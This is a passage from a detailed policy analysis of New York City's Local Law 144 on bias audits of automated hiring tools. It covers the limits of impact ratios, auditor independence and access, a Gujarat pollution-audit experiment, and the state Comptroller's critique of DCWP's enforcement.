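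All three measures require data on how people performed. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can calculate these measures for all applicants from hiring records alone. The vendor can often calculate them before release, because the data it used to build the tool usually include outcomes. But those outcomes may be biased. If managers gave women unfairly low reviews, a tool that gave women similarly low scores would look accurate.

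The ratio also doesn't show why groups' rates differ. Gaebler and colleagues note that the difference may come from bias in the model or from applicants' qualifications. Separating the two requires an experiment, such as a paired-résumé test. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that equal ratios don't rule out unfair treatment, since a model that ignores race may still use a related trait, such as the languages a person speaks. They ask whether the city wants proportional outcomes or equal treatment of individuals. The Council never specified which, and the choice matters because a tool can meet either standard while failing the other.

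Part of their solution is to compare hires with the city's census population, which is a poor benchmark for many jobs. If 90 percent of the applicants for a nursing job are women, a tool that picked applicants at random would seem biased against men.

The required results don't cover age or disability. Software that rejected everyone over 55 could have perfect ratios for sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits cover both, as well as pregnancy. Age would be fairly easy to add if employers collected it. Disability would be much harder, because disabilities differ so much and many applicants have good reason not to disclose them. A single ratio for "disabled applicants" could easily look acceptable even if a video tool worked badly for people with speech impairments. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the federal data collection that supplies the city's existing categories,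 as Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

The required metrics also leave out people who never apply. Suppose 100 men and 100 women consider applying, and if they all did, the tool would advance 50 men and 30 women. The women's selection rate would then be 0.60 times the men's. If the prospect of a video interview deters 40 women whom the tool would have rejected, it advances 30 of the remaining 60 and the ratio rises to 1.00. A recruitment drive can lower the ratio. If 50 women apply in addition to the original 100 and the tool advances ten of them, 40 women advance instead of 30, but the ratio falls to 0.53.

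Finally, the audit covers only the tool, not the hiring process around it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compare this to judging a finished dish by one ingredient. If a tool advances men and women at the same rate, but interviewers then hire 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, the published ratio is still 1.00. The audit also doesn't measure whether human reviewers would have done better than the tool.

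### The case for a simple ratio

The ratio is simple and familiar. An auditor can calculate it in minutes from only each applicant's group and result, and employers have used similar figures for decades. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), an analysis from personnel research, credits the rule with intuitive appeal and "arithmetic directness" but also finds many ambiguities in it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call the ratio limited and misleading on its own, but they understand why the city chose a metric that doesn't require data on job performance.

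Leaving out performance data also protects against biased reviews. If managers have underrated women for years, accuracy tests will use those reviews as the correct answers, but the impact ratio will still show that the tool advances fewer women. Raghavan and Kim therefore want to keep such comparisons alongside their three additional measures.

A low ratio can also prompt a developer to look for a better model. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in their effects on different groups. The ratios varied a lot across the ten models that Filippi and colleagues examined. At the company's cut-off, the ratio for Black candidates was 1.00 in model 2 but 0.70 in model 3. The team did not report the models' accuracy, so model 2 may have been less accurate, but a company that saw those figures would have good reason to check whether it was.

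This analysis supports using the ratio as an inexpensive first screen, but not treating a good ratio as proof that a tool is fair. The screen is useful only if someone investigates bad results, which Local Law 144 does not require.

### What better reporting would fix

Auditors could fix several of these defects with data that they or the employer already have. Others need a different kind of test.

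| Defect | Remedy | Better reporting or another test? |
|---|---|---|
| The median differs from the real cut-off | Ratios at the employer's cut-off and several others | Reporting |
| Pooling hides or creates gaps | Separate results for each employer and type of job | Reporting |
| Small samples produce low ratios by chance | Confidence intervals | Reporting |
| Later human decisions go unmeasured | Rates at every stage, including job offers | Reporting |
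| Age is missing | Results by age group | Reporting, once employers collect ages |
| The tool may predict performance badly, or worse for some groups | Accuracy and calibration by group | Another test, using performance data |
| The cause of a gap is unclear | Paired-résumé tests | Another test |
| Disability is missing | Trials with people who have particular disabilities | Another test |
| Some people never apply | Research on who was put off, and why | Another test |
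| Human reviewers might do better or worse | The same applications scored by the tool and by people | Another test |
| The company may supply flattering data | Inspections in which the regulator runs the tool | Another test |

The reporting changes would take little work, and the confidence intervals could be calculated from the applicant numbers and rates that audits already have to publish. Separate results for each employer would be the most valuable change, but employers would also resist it most, because a pooled figure is much less useful to a litigator suing any one of them.

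For many of the other tests, the auditor needs to run the tool on applications it chooses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should always have at least this much access, which vendors can give without revealing their code. Some auditors already do more than the required arithmetic. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who audit under the law, adds checks on governance and risk on the grounds that a purely mathematical view of bias is insufficient. These checks may reveal careless management, but they can't establish whether a tool is accurate for women. That requires performance data, which the vendor is most likely to have, but Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors.

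## Interviews with auditors: access, independence and the audit market

Auditors can measure only what employers and vendors let them see, and those same companies choose and pay them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people about how this works in practice. They sent 42 invitations and held the interviews by video call between July 2023 and January 2024. Eleven interviewees conducted audits under the law, two prepared companies for audits, and one certified other people's audits. The other three were a consultant, a tool developer and someone from an employment platform.

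The interviewees were a small and partly self-selected group. The researchers found them through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. Some of the researchers had also commented on DCWP's draft rule, so they weren't neutral. The auditors weren't neutral either, because they would earn more from a broader law and so had reason to complain that this one was narrow. But few other people know how these audits work from the inside.

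### The employer owes the audit and the vendor has the data

If a retailer screens résumés with a vendor's software, the retailer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor runs the software and may hold the scores. The auditor works for the retailer and has no agreement with the vendor, so the auditor and the retailer have to persuade the vendor to hand over the records. The vendor may want to protect its trade secrets or applicants' personal information. It also has little to gain from an audit that might show a low impact ratio for a product it sells to many other companies.

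One auditor called vendors "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying with the NYC law" and described having to get rather aggressive with them. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between client and vendor had kept them from getting data they needed. Vendors that cooperate often provide only a limited extract of their data, through a database or a software interface.

The Council's original bill would have avoided this by putting the duty on vendors. Groves and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be headquartered there. A companion report, *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), instead lists it among the changes that followed public comments and lobbying by large employers and vendors. Both explanations could be true.

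A vendor can also commission the audit, which makes access much easier. But then the company whose product is being tested chooses and pays the auditor.

Employers can also limit access. One auditor said some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after the initial results showed a problem. They may simply have wanted to find a mistake. But if clients supply more data only after a bad result, they will correct errors that make a tool look biased but not those that make it look fair.

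Other clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and therefore concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. Some auditors filled in missing data by guessing demographics from names, which DCWP forbids. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the US population is. That assumption gives an estimate of how many women applied but not of how many the tool selected, so an auditor can't use it to calculate a selection rate.

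Even with good records, auditors have a lot of discretion. One pointed out that DCWP says very little about sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor said they would never do so, and nothing in the interviews shows that others did, but a reader of the published audit report would have no way to tell whether the rows had been picked this way.

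### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, compares the kinds of access an auditor might have. They recommend at least "black-box" access, which lets the auditor submit any input to the finished system and see the output. They compare it to crash-testing a car. With access to the model's internal parameters, an auditor could also inspect every component.

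| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out | Required by Local Law 144? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past applicants and their results | How often the tool favoured each group among those applicants | Yes, unless the records are too thin |
| Black-box access | How the tool scores applications that the auditor chooses, such as two résumés that differ only in the name | No |
| The model's internal parameters | The same, and potentially how the model reaches its scores | No |
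| Training data, training methods or the model's design | What the developers did, including obvious mistakes, but not how the finished tool behaves | No |

An audit of historical records falls short of this minimum because the auditor doesn't have to use the tool. An auditor who creates test data should need at least black-box access to score the data, but Landed's auditor avoided this by inventing the scores too.

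Documents about how a company built a tool can't replace a test of the tool, because two models trained on the same data by the same method can differ in accuracy and fairness. But documents can reveal causes that a test of outputs would miss. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" in deciding what users saw. This amplified emotional posts, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An outside tester might have noticed more angry posts without learning why, while an auditor with the training documents could have questioned the weighting. In hiring, the documents might show that a vendor had trained its model on managers' past ratings, which would be a good reason to check those ratings for bias.

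Cen and Alur also argue that black-box tests work better on software than on people. A recruiter who knows about an audit can pretend to judge applicants differently, and asking a whole hiring department to reassess hundreds of applications would take far too long. An auditor can run the same applications through software with little effort and see how it actually behaves, provided the vendor supplies the version employers use, with the same settings.

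### Disagreement about what an auditor does

DCWP defined the calculations for a bias audit in detail but hardly defined the auditor's job. Groves and colleagues found people doing four different jobs: preparing a company's data and paperwork, carrying out the audit, advising the company on reducing disparities, and certifying that an audit had followed a proper method. Several people did more than one.

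Two interviewees from a company that prepares clients for audits refused to call themselves auditors. One explained that an auditor is an independent authority and that "nothing that an auditor does should be taken as advice". Another interviewee, however, said they had to work closely with clients on their data before they could audit them properly. Bad data can ruin an audit, but an auditor who has spent months improving a client's system ends up judging their own work. Financial regulation deals with this conflict by separating the roles. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on company accounts, bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

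Employers had a few early audits done in-house, on the theory that another department was independent enough. DCWP's rule clearly forbids this, because no one who works for the employer during the audit can be the auditor.

The usual description of Local Law 144 as a "third-party" audit mandate is debatable. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not, as with a regulator or journalist. By that definition, the law requires external audits. The ACLU-led team that collected the published reports was a third party and had no client to please, but it could read only what employers and vendors had posted.

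Being paid by the client also affects whose interests an auditor considers. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, one auditor said they cared about candidates but did not think it was their job to meet both the candidates' needs and the client's.

### What the independence rule allows

DCWP bars auditors who were involved with the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial stake in either. The rule still allows the audited company to choose and pay its auditor, and to hire a different one the following year. It also allows auditors to audit existing clients, as many of the interviewees did.

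The rule doesn't mention auditors selling other services. Some auditors in the study also sold ethics training, software, legal advice or help managing data. Two interviewees said this work was more lucrative than an audit, which a client needs at most once a year. An auditor who helps redesign a tool has arguably helped develop it and so could not audit it the next year, but DCWP has not said when advice counts as development.

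These extra services may do some good. One auditor said that the law had made clients think about using AI responsibly, and that the audit gave each company a single document describing its system. Auditors sell these services, so it would be useful to ask their clients about the benefits too.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, has stricter rules for auditors than New York City's law, though platforms still choose their own. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors must have proven expertise and technical competence, have no conflicts of interest, and rotate. Cen and Alur write that an auditor can serve the same platform for at most ten consecutive years.

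### A small market with an unofficial pass mark

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 published reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about nine of them and BABL AI about seven, which together make up 57 percent. The three firms' shares of all audits could be quite different, because some clients paid for audits and then withheld them. Employers that published reports in both 2023 and 2024 nearly always kept the same auditor. They may have been satisfied with the work, wanted to avoid the bother of switching, or found an auditor who was easy on them.

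The firms disagree about what an auditor needs to know. DCI Consulting, in a blog post called *Choose Your Auditor Wisely*, notes that the law doesn't require any expertise, so in theory anyone who avoids the three exclusions can claim to be an auditor. DCI recommends industrial psychologists with experience of employment law and adverse-impact statistics, a service it sells, and says that expertise in AI has "no meaningful relevance" to these audits. This is about right for the arithmetic that the city requires, but it would be wrong for an audit that tested the tool itself.

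In its post, DCI also presents a skilled auditor as protection for the client. It warns that anyone can run significance tests on the published figures, and that large pooled samples will routinely show statistically significant gaps. This is a reasonable service to offer an employer, but applicants would hardly expect an independent auditor to advertise it.

Auditors at BABL AI warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that very little stops auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible to win business. Clients can then go "opinion shopping", the financial sector's term for seeking an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. Audit firms that hold themselves to stricter independence standards risk losing customers.

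The law sets no pass mark, but nine of the 17 people Groves and colleagues interviewed described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. The rule's 0.8 threshold therefore works as an unofficial pass mark, which gives employers a reason to shop for a favourable audit. An auditor can help a client reach the threshold without falsifying anything, for example by choosing a convenient period or pooling the client's records with those of other employers.

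### A fuller audit, designed by an audit firm

The BABL AI framework, by Khoa Lam and five colleagues, also proposes a more demanding kind of audit. All six worked for BABL AI, which had used the framework to sell audits under Local Law 144 since 2022. They acknowledge a business interest in the wide adoption of audits.

They call their proposal a "criterion audit". The auditor judges the company against published criteria and gives a formal opinion on whether it meets them. For Local Law 144 they wrote 14 criteria in three groups:

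- **Disparate impact (eight criteria).** The company must define the tool, the data and the outcome it measures, and report the impact ratios. It must justify its choices, such as counting interviews rather than job offers as the favourable outcome. If the tool selects people, it must also test whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant.
- **Governance (three criteria).** The company must make someone accountable for the risk of bias, give them real influence over changes to the product, and show that they have been doing the job.
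- **Risk assessment (three criteria).** The company must have looked for likely sources of bias and evaluated them.

Each part should inform the others. In one of the framework's examples, a risk assessment finds that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should then check whether the company's calculations account for this. A ratio based on who reaches the first page would be far more useful here than one based on who scores above the median. An auditor who did only the calculations the city requires might never learn that being on the first page affects who gets contacted.

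The company usually runs the tests itself and the auditor checks its work, as in BABL AI's audit of Eightfold. Lam and colleagues argue that this can improve independence, because auditors who run their own tests may not judge them impartially. They also acknowledge that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Their argument for independence is weak. An auditor may be biased toward their own methods, but a vendor has much more to lose from a bad result, and a second auditor could check the first one's tests. The stronger reason for the arrangement is that reviewing a company's existing tests takes less work than repeating them.

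Lam and colleagues also say that auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, but that most training currently happens on the job. By their definition, then, nobody can yet carry out a complete criterion audit. Their proposal would still be a clear improvement on a page of ratios because it would make companies explain their choices, but it would not change who hires the auditor.

### An experiment with auditors' incentives

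The best evidence on whether hiring and paying one's own auditor distorts the results comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm, which they chose and paid themselves.

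This system had stronger formal safeguards than New York's. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

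The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits "back-checks".
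- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also had independent engineers recheck a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand, so that they could compare the engineers' findings with the auditors' reports.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
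| Soot and dust readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits than back-checks showed compliance, across all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

("Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.) The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

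About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), an earlier report on the project, covers a separate part of the experiment that doubled government inspections from about two a year to four. In its preliminary analysis, the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

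The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, auditors have a reason to be lenient even with back-checks, because leniency wins repeat business.

### How far this applies to hiring tools

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is the same in New York, but the experiment doesn't prove that New York's auditors skew their results. The city could check by recalculating a random sample of audits.

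Back-checks would be easier for hiring tools than for factories in one respect, because recalculating an impact ratio from the same records should give the same result, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a recalculation would not reveal whether a client had left out inconvenient records. To detect such omissions, the checker would need the complete records or access to the tool, and therefore some power over the vendor.

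The larger difference is that Gujarat's regulator enforced legal limits on pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the plants. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to have consequences. An employer in New York can publish an accurate ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Under the new system, about 30 percent of plants still submitted no audit in each year, which was not significantly different from the rate under the old system. In New York, the biggest problem is that so few employers publish audits, and better incentives for auditors would not fix that. They might even make it worse, because an employer that could no longer choose a friendly auditor would have more reason to reweight its hiring criteria to escape the law.

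Central payment also raises the problem of who would fund it. The researchers paid Gujarat's auditors from funds raised for the study, but a city would probably have to charge the companies it regulates. DCWP does not know which employers the law covers, so it would not know whom to bill. Charging vendors would be simpler, since only 22 supplied the tools in the published reports, but the law would first have to cover vendors.

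The experiment is therefore a good argument for not letting companies choose their own auditors, but only if the law also identifies who needs an audit and attaches consequences to the result.

### Accrediting auditors

Many proposals focus instead on the auditors' qualifications, an approach New York has not taken. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) recommended formal evaluation of algorithmic auditors and possibly accreditation. Groves and colleagues want official standards of practice and suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. They also point to the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a new non-governmental group that aims to define standards.

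Accreditation would mainly improve competence. A basic exam should be enough to stop auditors from treating random numbers as a tool's scores, and the threat of losing a licence would give them a reason to take more care. Accreditation would do less to reduce conflicts of interest. Gujarat's auditors were certified, but under the old system their reports showed compliance far more often than the back-checks did.

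An accrediting body would also have to decide what auditors should know. DCI would presumably test employment law and statistics, while BABL AI would add ethics and risk management. Any syllabus would favour the firms that already teach it, so the body would need to be independent of the audit firms too.

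## What a state inspection found about enforcement

DCWP is supposed to notice when an employer fails to post a required audit or posts one that breaks the rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, published a report on DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

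The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's Commission on Human Rights and its Office of Technology and Innovation, which advises other agencies on technical questions. They also read DCWP's procedures, phoned in test complaints and rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed. This description comes from Timko and Schmidt, who have a stake in the subject because their firm, DCI Consulting, produced about a fifth of the audit reports in the ACLU-led dataset. Some of the 32 companies were therefore probably its clients.

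### Complaints that went to the wrong office

New Yorkers can report an employer by calling 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, and only three reached DCWP, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Operators sent eight to the state's Department of Labor, which does not enforce the law, and told the remaining caller to take the complaint to the employer. RiskTemplate sells compliance templates and is not an ideal source, but DLA Piper also reports that 75 percent of the calls were misdirected.

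Timko and Schmidt report that the system did not log most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that its records often omitted what a complaint was about or how DCWP had handled it. People who tried to complain online found no clear instructions for doing so under this law.

DCWP received two complaints in the two years, by RiskTemplate's count. A city spokesperson had told SHRM in early 2024 that there were none, so both probably arrived after that. The Comptroller's staff made six times as many complaints while testing the phone line. (Timko and Schmidt write that "many complaints" went unresolved or got an inadequate review. That is hard to square with a total of two, unless they include calls that the city logged under some other heading.)

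Misrouted calls explain only a small part of the low number of complaints. If one call in four gets through, two complaints suggest about eight attempts. That rate comes from only twelve test calls, so the true rate could be much lower. But even if only one call in 20 got through, two complaints would suggest about 40 attempts in two years, still very few for a city of New York's size. Fixing the phone line is worth doing, but it would probably bring DCWP a few dozen complaints at most.

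### Why so few people complain

An underpaid worker can see the shortfall on her pay slip, but an applicant rejected by software usually gets the same email as one rejected by a recruiter. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer that "used an AEDT but did not" meet the law's requirements. To do that, an applicant has to know that the employer used software and that the law covered it.

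An applicant would normally learn about the software from the notice that the law requires. But an employer that ignores the law altogether sends no notice, so its applicants see nothing to complain about. The applicants who know enough to complain are mostly those whose employers have complied at least in part. The Comptroller's office made a similar point in a newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx reposted as *Office of the New York State Comptroller* (2025). The office said DCWP had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and that applicants were often unaware that AI had screened them.

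Complaining also does little for the person who complains. As Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance*, the law gives job seekers no right to sue over a violation, though they can still sue for discrimination under other laws. A complaint about a missing audit is likely to produce, at most, a modest fine paid to the city long after someone else has been hired.

Better publicity might help a little, but applicants who know about the law still can't report a tool if they don't know an employer used it. In testimony to the City Council in June 2025, Mayuga described roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates, and notices to community boards, faith groups and business associations. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a paper by two lawyers in private practice, the Comptroller's staff found that DCWP had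 not kept up this outreach. Both accounts can be true, since most of what Mayuga described took place around the time the agency wrote and introduced the rules.

### A second look at 32 companies

DCWP relied partly on complaints, but it also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

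If all 17 possible violations are real, DCWP missed at least 16 of them. But nobody has established how many are real, because DCWP declined to investigate them all. They may also involve far fewer than 17 companies, since one bad audit can break several rules.

The count of seventeen may be too low. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86 percent of audits. If the date were missing as often at these 32 companies, about 27 of them would have broken the requirement to include it. The Comptroller's count may be lower because some companies added the date later, or because staff concentrated on more serious faults.

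DCWP had an arrangement with the Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice and an "Enforcement Workbook" that set out a formal procedure. DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law. Mayuga had told the Council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for this law. That is a fair complaint about the Council and the then mayor, who gave a technical job to an agency that mostly regulates shops and employers. It doesn't explain why DCWP, which had consulted the technology office when it wrote the rules, didn't do so when it applied them.

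Many of the necessary checks are not technical. Seeing whether an audit is more than a year old only requires reading its date, but DCWP did not routinely do this, according to Timko and Schmidt. The dates matter because 12 of the 25 reports from 2023 in the ACLU-led dataset were not followed by a newer one. DCWP could easily have started by emailing each of those employers to ask whether it still used the tool.

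The larger weakness is that DCWP chose companies from the Cornell and ACLU lists of those with published audits, so its review can't show how many other employers should have published one. In the student search, 373 of 391 employers had no audit report on their websites, and neither DCWP's review nor the Comptroller's recheck covered employers like these. The 17 problems found at 32 companies can't be extrapolated to them, because a company that publishes an audit can make mistakes in it, while one that publishes nothing either needs no audit or has broken the law completely.

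Reviewing only published audits also gives employers another reason not to publish, on top of the existing risk of lawsuits. If DCWP becomes stricter with companies that have published audits, an employer would run some risk of a fine for a flaw in an audit it posts, but almost none if it posts nothing.

The Comptroller's staff tried to get around this by searching recent cases at the EEOC and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, for companies that sell or use hiring tools and might fall under the city's law. This search would find only companies already named in a case or complaint, but some of them might never have posted an audit.

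### Whether DCWP can investigate without a complaint

*Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, states that the law does not give DCWP "proactive investigatory or discovery powers". According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely attempts it.

Wright and colleagues describe Local Law 144 itself, which sets penalties but gives DCWP no special means of finding violations. The agency's general powers come mainly from the city's charter. According to Mondaq's *The Subpoena Power of the NYC Department of Consumer Affairs*, a legal article that uses DCWP's former name, the charter lets the commissioner "initiate his own investigations". WilmerHale states that the commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

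An employer could dispute whether these powers extend to hiring. In an older version of the New York City Charter, reproduced in NYC Laws' *Chapter 64*, the clause about the commissioner's own investigations concerns sales and advertising, but a separate clause, section 2203(f), grants the power to hold hearings, take testimony and serve subpoenas. DCWP's *Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) shows that the agency cited that section as part of its authority for the Local Law 144 rules. The agency evidently believes that the section applies to this law, and an employer that denied it would also be questioning part of the legal basis for the rules.

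The Comptroller is therefore right in practice. DCWP does not need a subpoena to read a careers page, check the date on an audit or ask an employer a question. Its review of the 32 companies was proactive, since nobody had complained about them.

DCWP would need a subpoena for employers that refuse to answer, and the lack of complaints could become a legal problem. The Mondaq article describes the *Lentini* case, in which the court did not require the commissioner to show probable cause but did require a basis stronger than "isolated or rare complaints by disgruntled customers". Two complaints in two years may not meet that standard. To use the subpoena, its strongest power, DCWP will probably need other evidence, such as an expired audit, a vendor's list of customers or a job advertisement that mentions automated screening.

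DCWP could subpoena hiring records to settle questions that outsiders can't. An employer might claim, for example, that the law doesn't apply because a résumé score counts no more than the recruiter's own judgment. If the records showed that nobody had read an application scoring below 70 in 40 straight vacancies, the software alone would have rejected those applicants, and the employer's claim would be very hard to defend. If the records showed that recruiters regularly chose people with low scores, the law probably wouldn't apply.

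This would work one employer at a time and would not catch companies that really have given the score slightly less weight. But it would test the many unchecked claims of "human involvement."

### What DCWP accepted and what it refused

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It gave limited resources, not limited powers, as its reason for relying mainly on complaints. It also acknowledged that the Comptroller's staff had provided useful insights. Of the 13 recommendations, it accepted ten in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt summarise the main ones:

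| What the Comptroller recommended | DCWP's answer |
|---|---|
| Clearer instructions for complaints, training across divisions and tracking of each complaint | Accepted |
| Technical advice from the Office of Technology and Innovation | Accepted |
| More thorough reviews of published audits | Accepted |
| Monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year | Accepted |
| Interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documents | Accepted |
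| Research into why so few people complain | Declined |
| A process for finding violations that nobody has complained about | Declined |
| A full investigation of the potential violations at the 32 companies | Declined, though it may review some |

(Ten acceptances and one partial acceptance leave only two outright refusals, so one of the last three rows is presumably the recommendation that DCWP accepted in part. The last is the likeliest.)

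The accepted changes are sensible and would meaningfully improve how DCWP handles complaints and reads audits. Demonstrations may be the most useful of them, because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can see whether it hides low-scoring applicants by default, which a table of impact ratios would not show.

DCWP's refusals are harder to defend. It had no evidence of widespread non-compliance largely because it had not collected any. Its phone line lost most of the test complaints, its own review found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17, and it had not looked at employers that published nothing. It then declined to find out why so few people complained, which was the obvious way to test whether the low number reflected compliance.

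DCWP could fairly answer that the Comptroller had no evidence of widespread non-compliance either. Nobody knows how many employers need an audit, and the 17 potential violations among companies that did publish may include many paperwork errors. DCWP also has a small budget and many laws to enforce, so it might reasonably give priority to cases of workers who have not been paid. But if the city accepts that priority, it should not expect employers to take the audit law very seriously.

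DCWP's answers preserve the incentive not to publish. The agency agreed to look more closely at employers that publish and to check that they publish again the next year, but it did not agree to look for employers that don't publish.

### Enforcement under a new commissioner

DCWP gave this reply before Sam Levine took over in January 2026. Levine ran consumer protection at the FTC from 2021 to 2025, according to his official DCWP biography, and his approach is very different from the "education-first" one that Mayuga described. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded DCWP's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that the agency has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations. If so, DCWP's main excuse for waiting for complaints has weakened.

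In a speech in late September 2026 on how the administration would regulate AI, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an article in The Chief, a newspaper for the city's public employees. Local Law 144 is one of the few existing city laws specifically about algorithms. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities at DCWP, along with personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The other three affect nearly every resident and generate complaints on their own, so hiring audits could easily end up a low priority.

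The best signs of change are the proactive investigations and first fines that Mills reports. If the investigations began in January 2026, DCWP reversed its refusal to look beyond complaints within weeks of its reply to the Comptroller. But without names or amounts, it is hard to tell whether DCWP has fined two companies or 50, or whether any of them had published nothing. Fines against unnamed companies also do little to deter other employers, who need to hear that a company like theirs was fined.

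DLA Piper, Washington Legal Foundation and RiskTemplate all expect tougher enforcement. They may be right, but the lawyers and consultants who made these predictions sell advice or products to worried employers, and lawyers gave similar warnings when the law took effect in 2023. A published list of enforcement actions would be much better evidence.

The rules have hardly changed. DCWP has no amendment to the Local Law 144 rule on its current agenda, so employers can still use the easiest way to avoid the law. WilmerHale describes proposed rules on hidden fees and AI chatbots, and a bill, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, introduced in the City Council on 12 November 2026. The bill would let DCWP act against grossly unfair business practices without first writing a rule about each one. It defines those practices in terms of consumers and the prices they pay, so it is unlikely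 to help job applicants.

The Council has shown more interest in studying hiring tools than in changing the audit law. On 18 December 2025, about two weeks after the Comptroller's report, it passed the bill that became Local Law 25 of 2026. Mayuga had testified on an earlier version, which would have put DCWP on a task force about AI and the civil service. The final version instead requires the city's information technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring. It uses Local Law 144's definition of an AEDT but does not change the audit requirement. A report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself.

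On 5 October 2026 the Council held a citywide hearing on AI. Participants included technology companies, former AI researchers and worker advocates. The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still considering how to regulate AI after the hearing. The bill it covers would produce a study of those effects.

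## Experiments on general-purpose models used to screen applicants

DCWP has agreed to watch demonstrations of hiring tools. A demonstration can show officials how a tool works, but checking whether it treats women's and men's applications alike requires running matched applications through it and comparing the results. Researchers have done this repeatedly with large language models, the general-purpose text models on which vendors and employers now build hiring tools. In the studies below, researchers wrote their own prompts and did not test commercial hiring products, so the results show how such tools can behave but don't establish how any New York employer's tool behaves.

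### From a language model to a hiring tool

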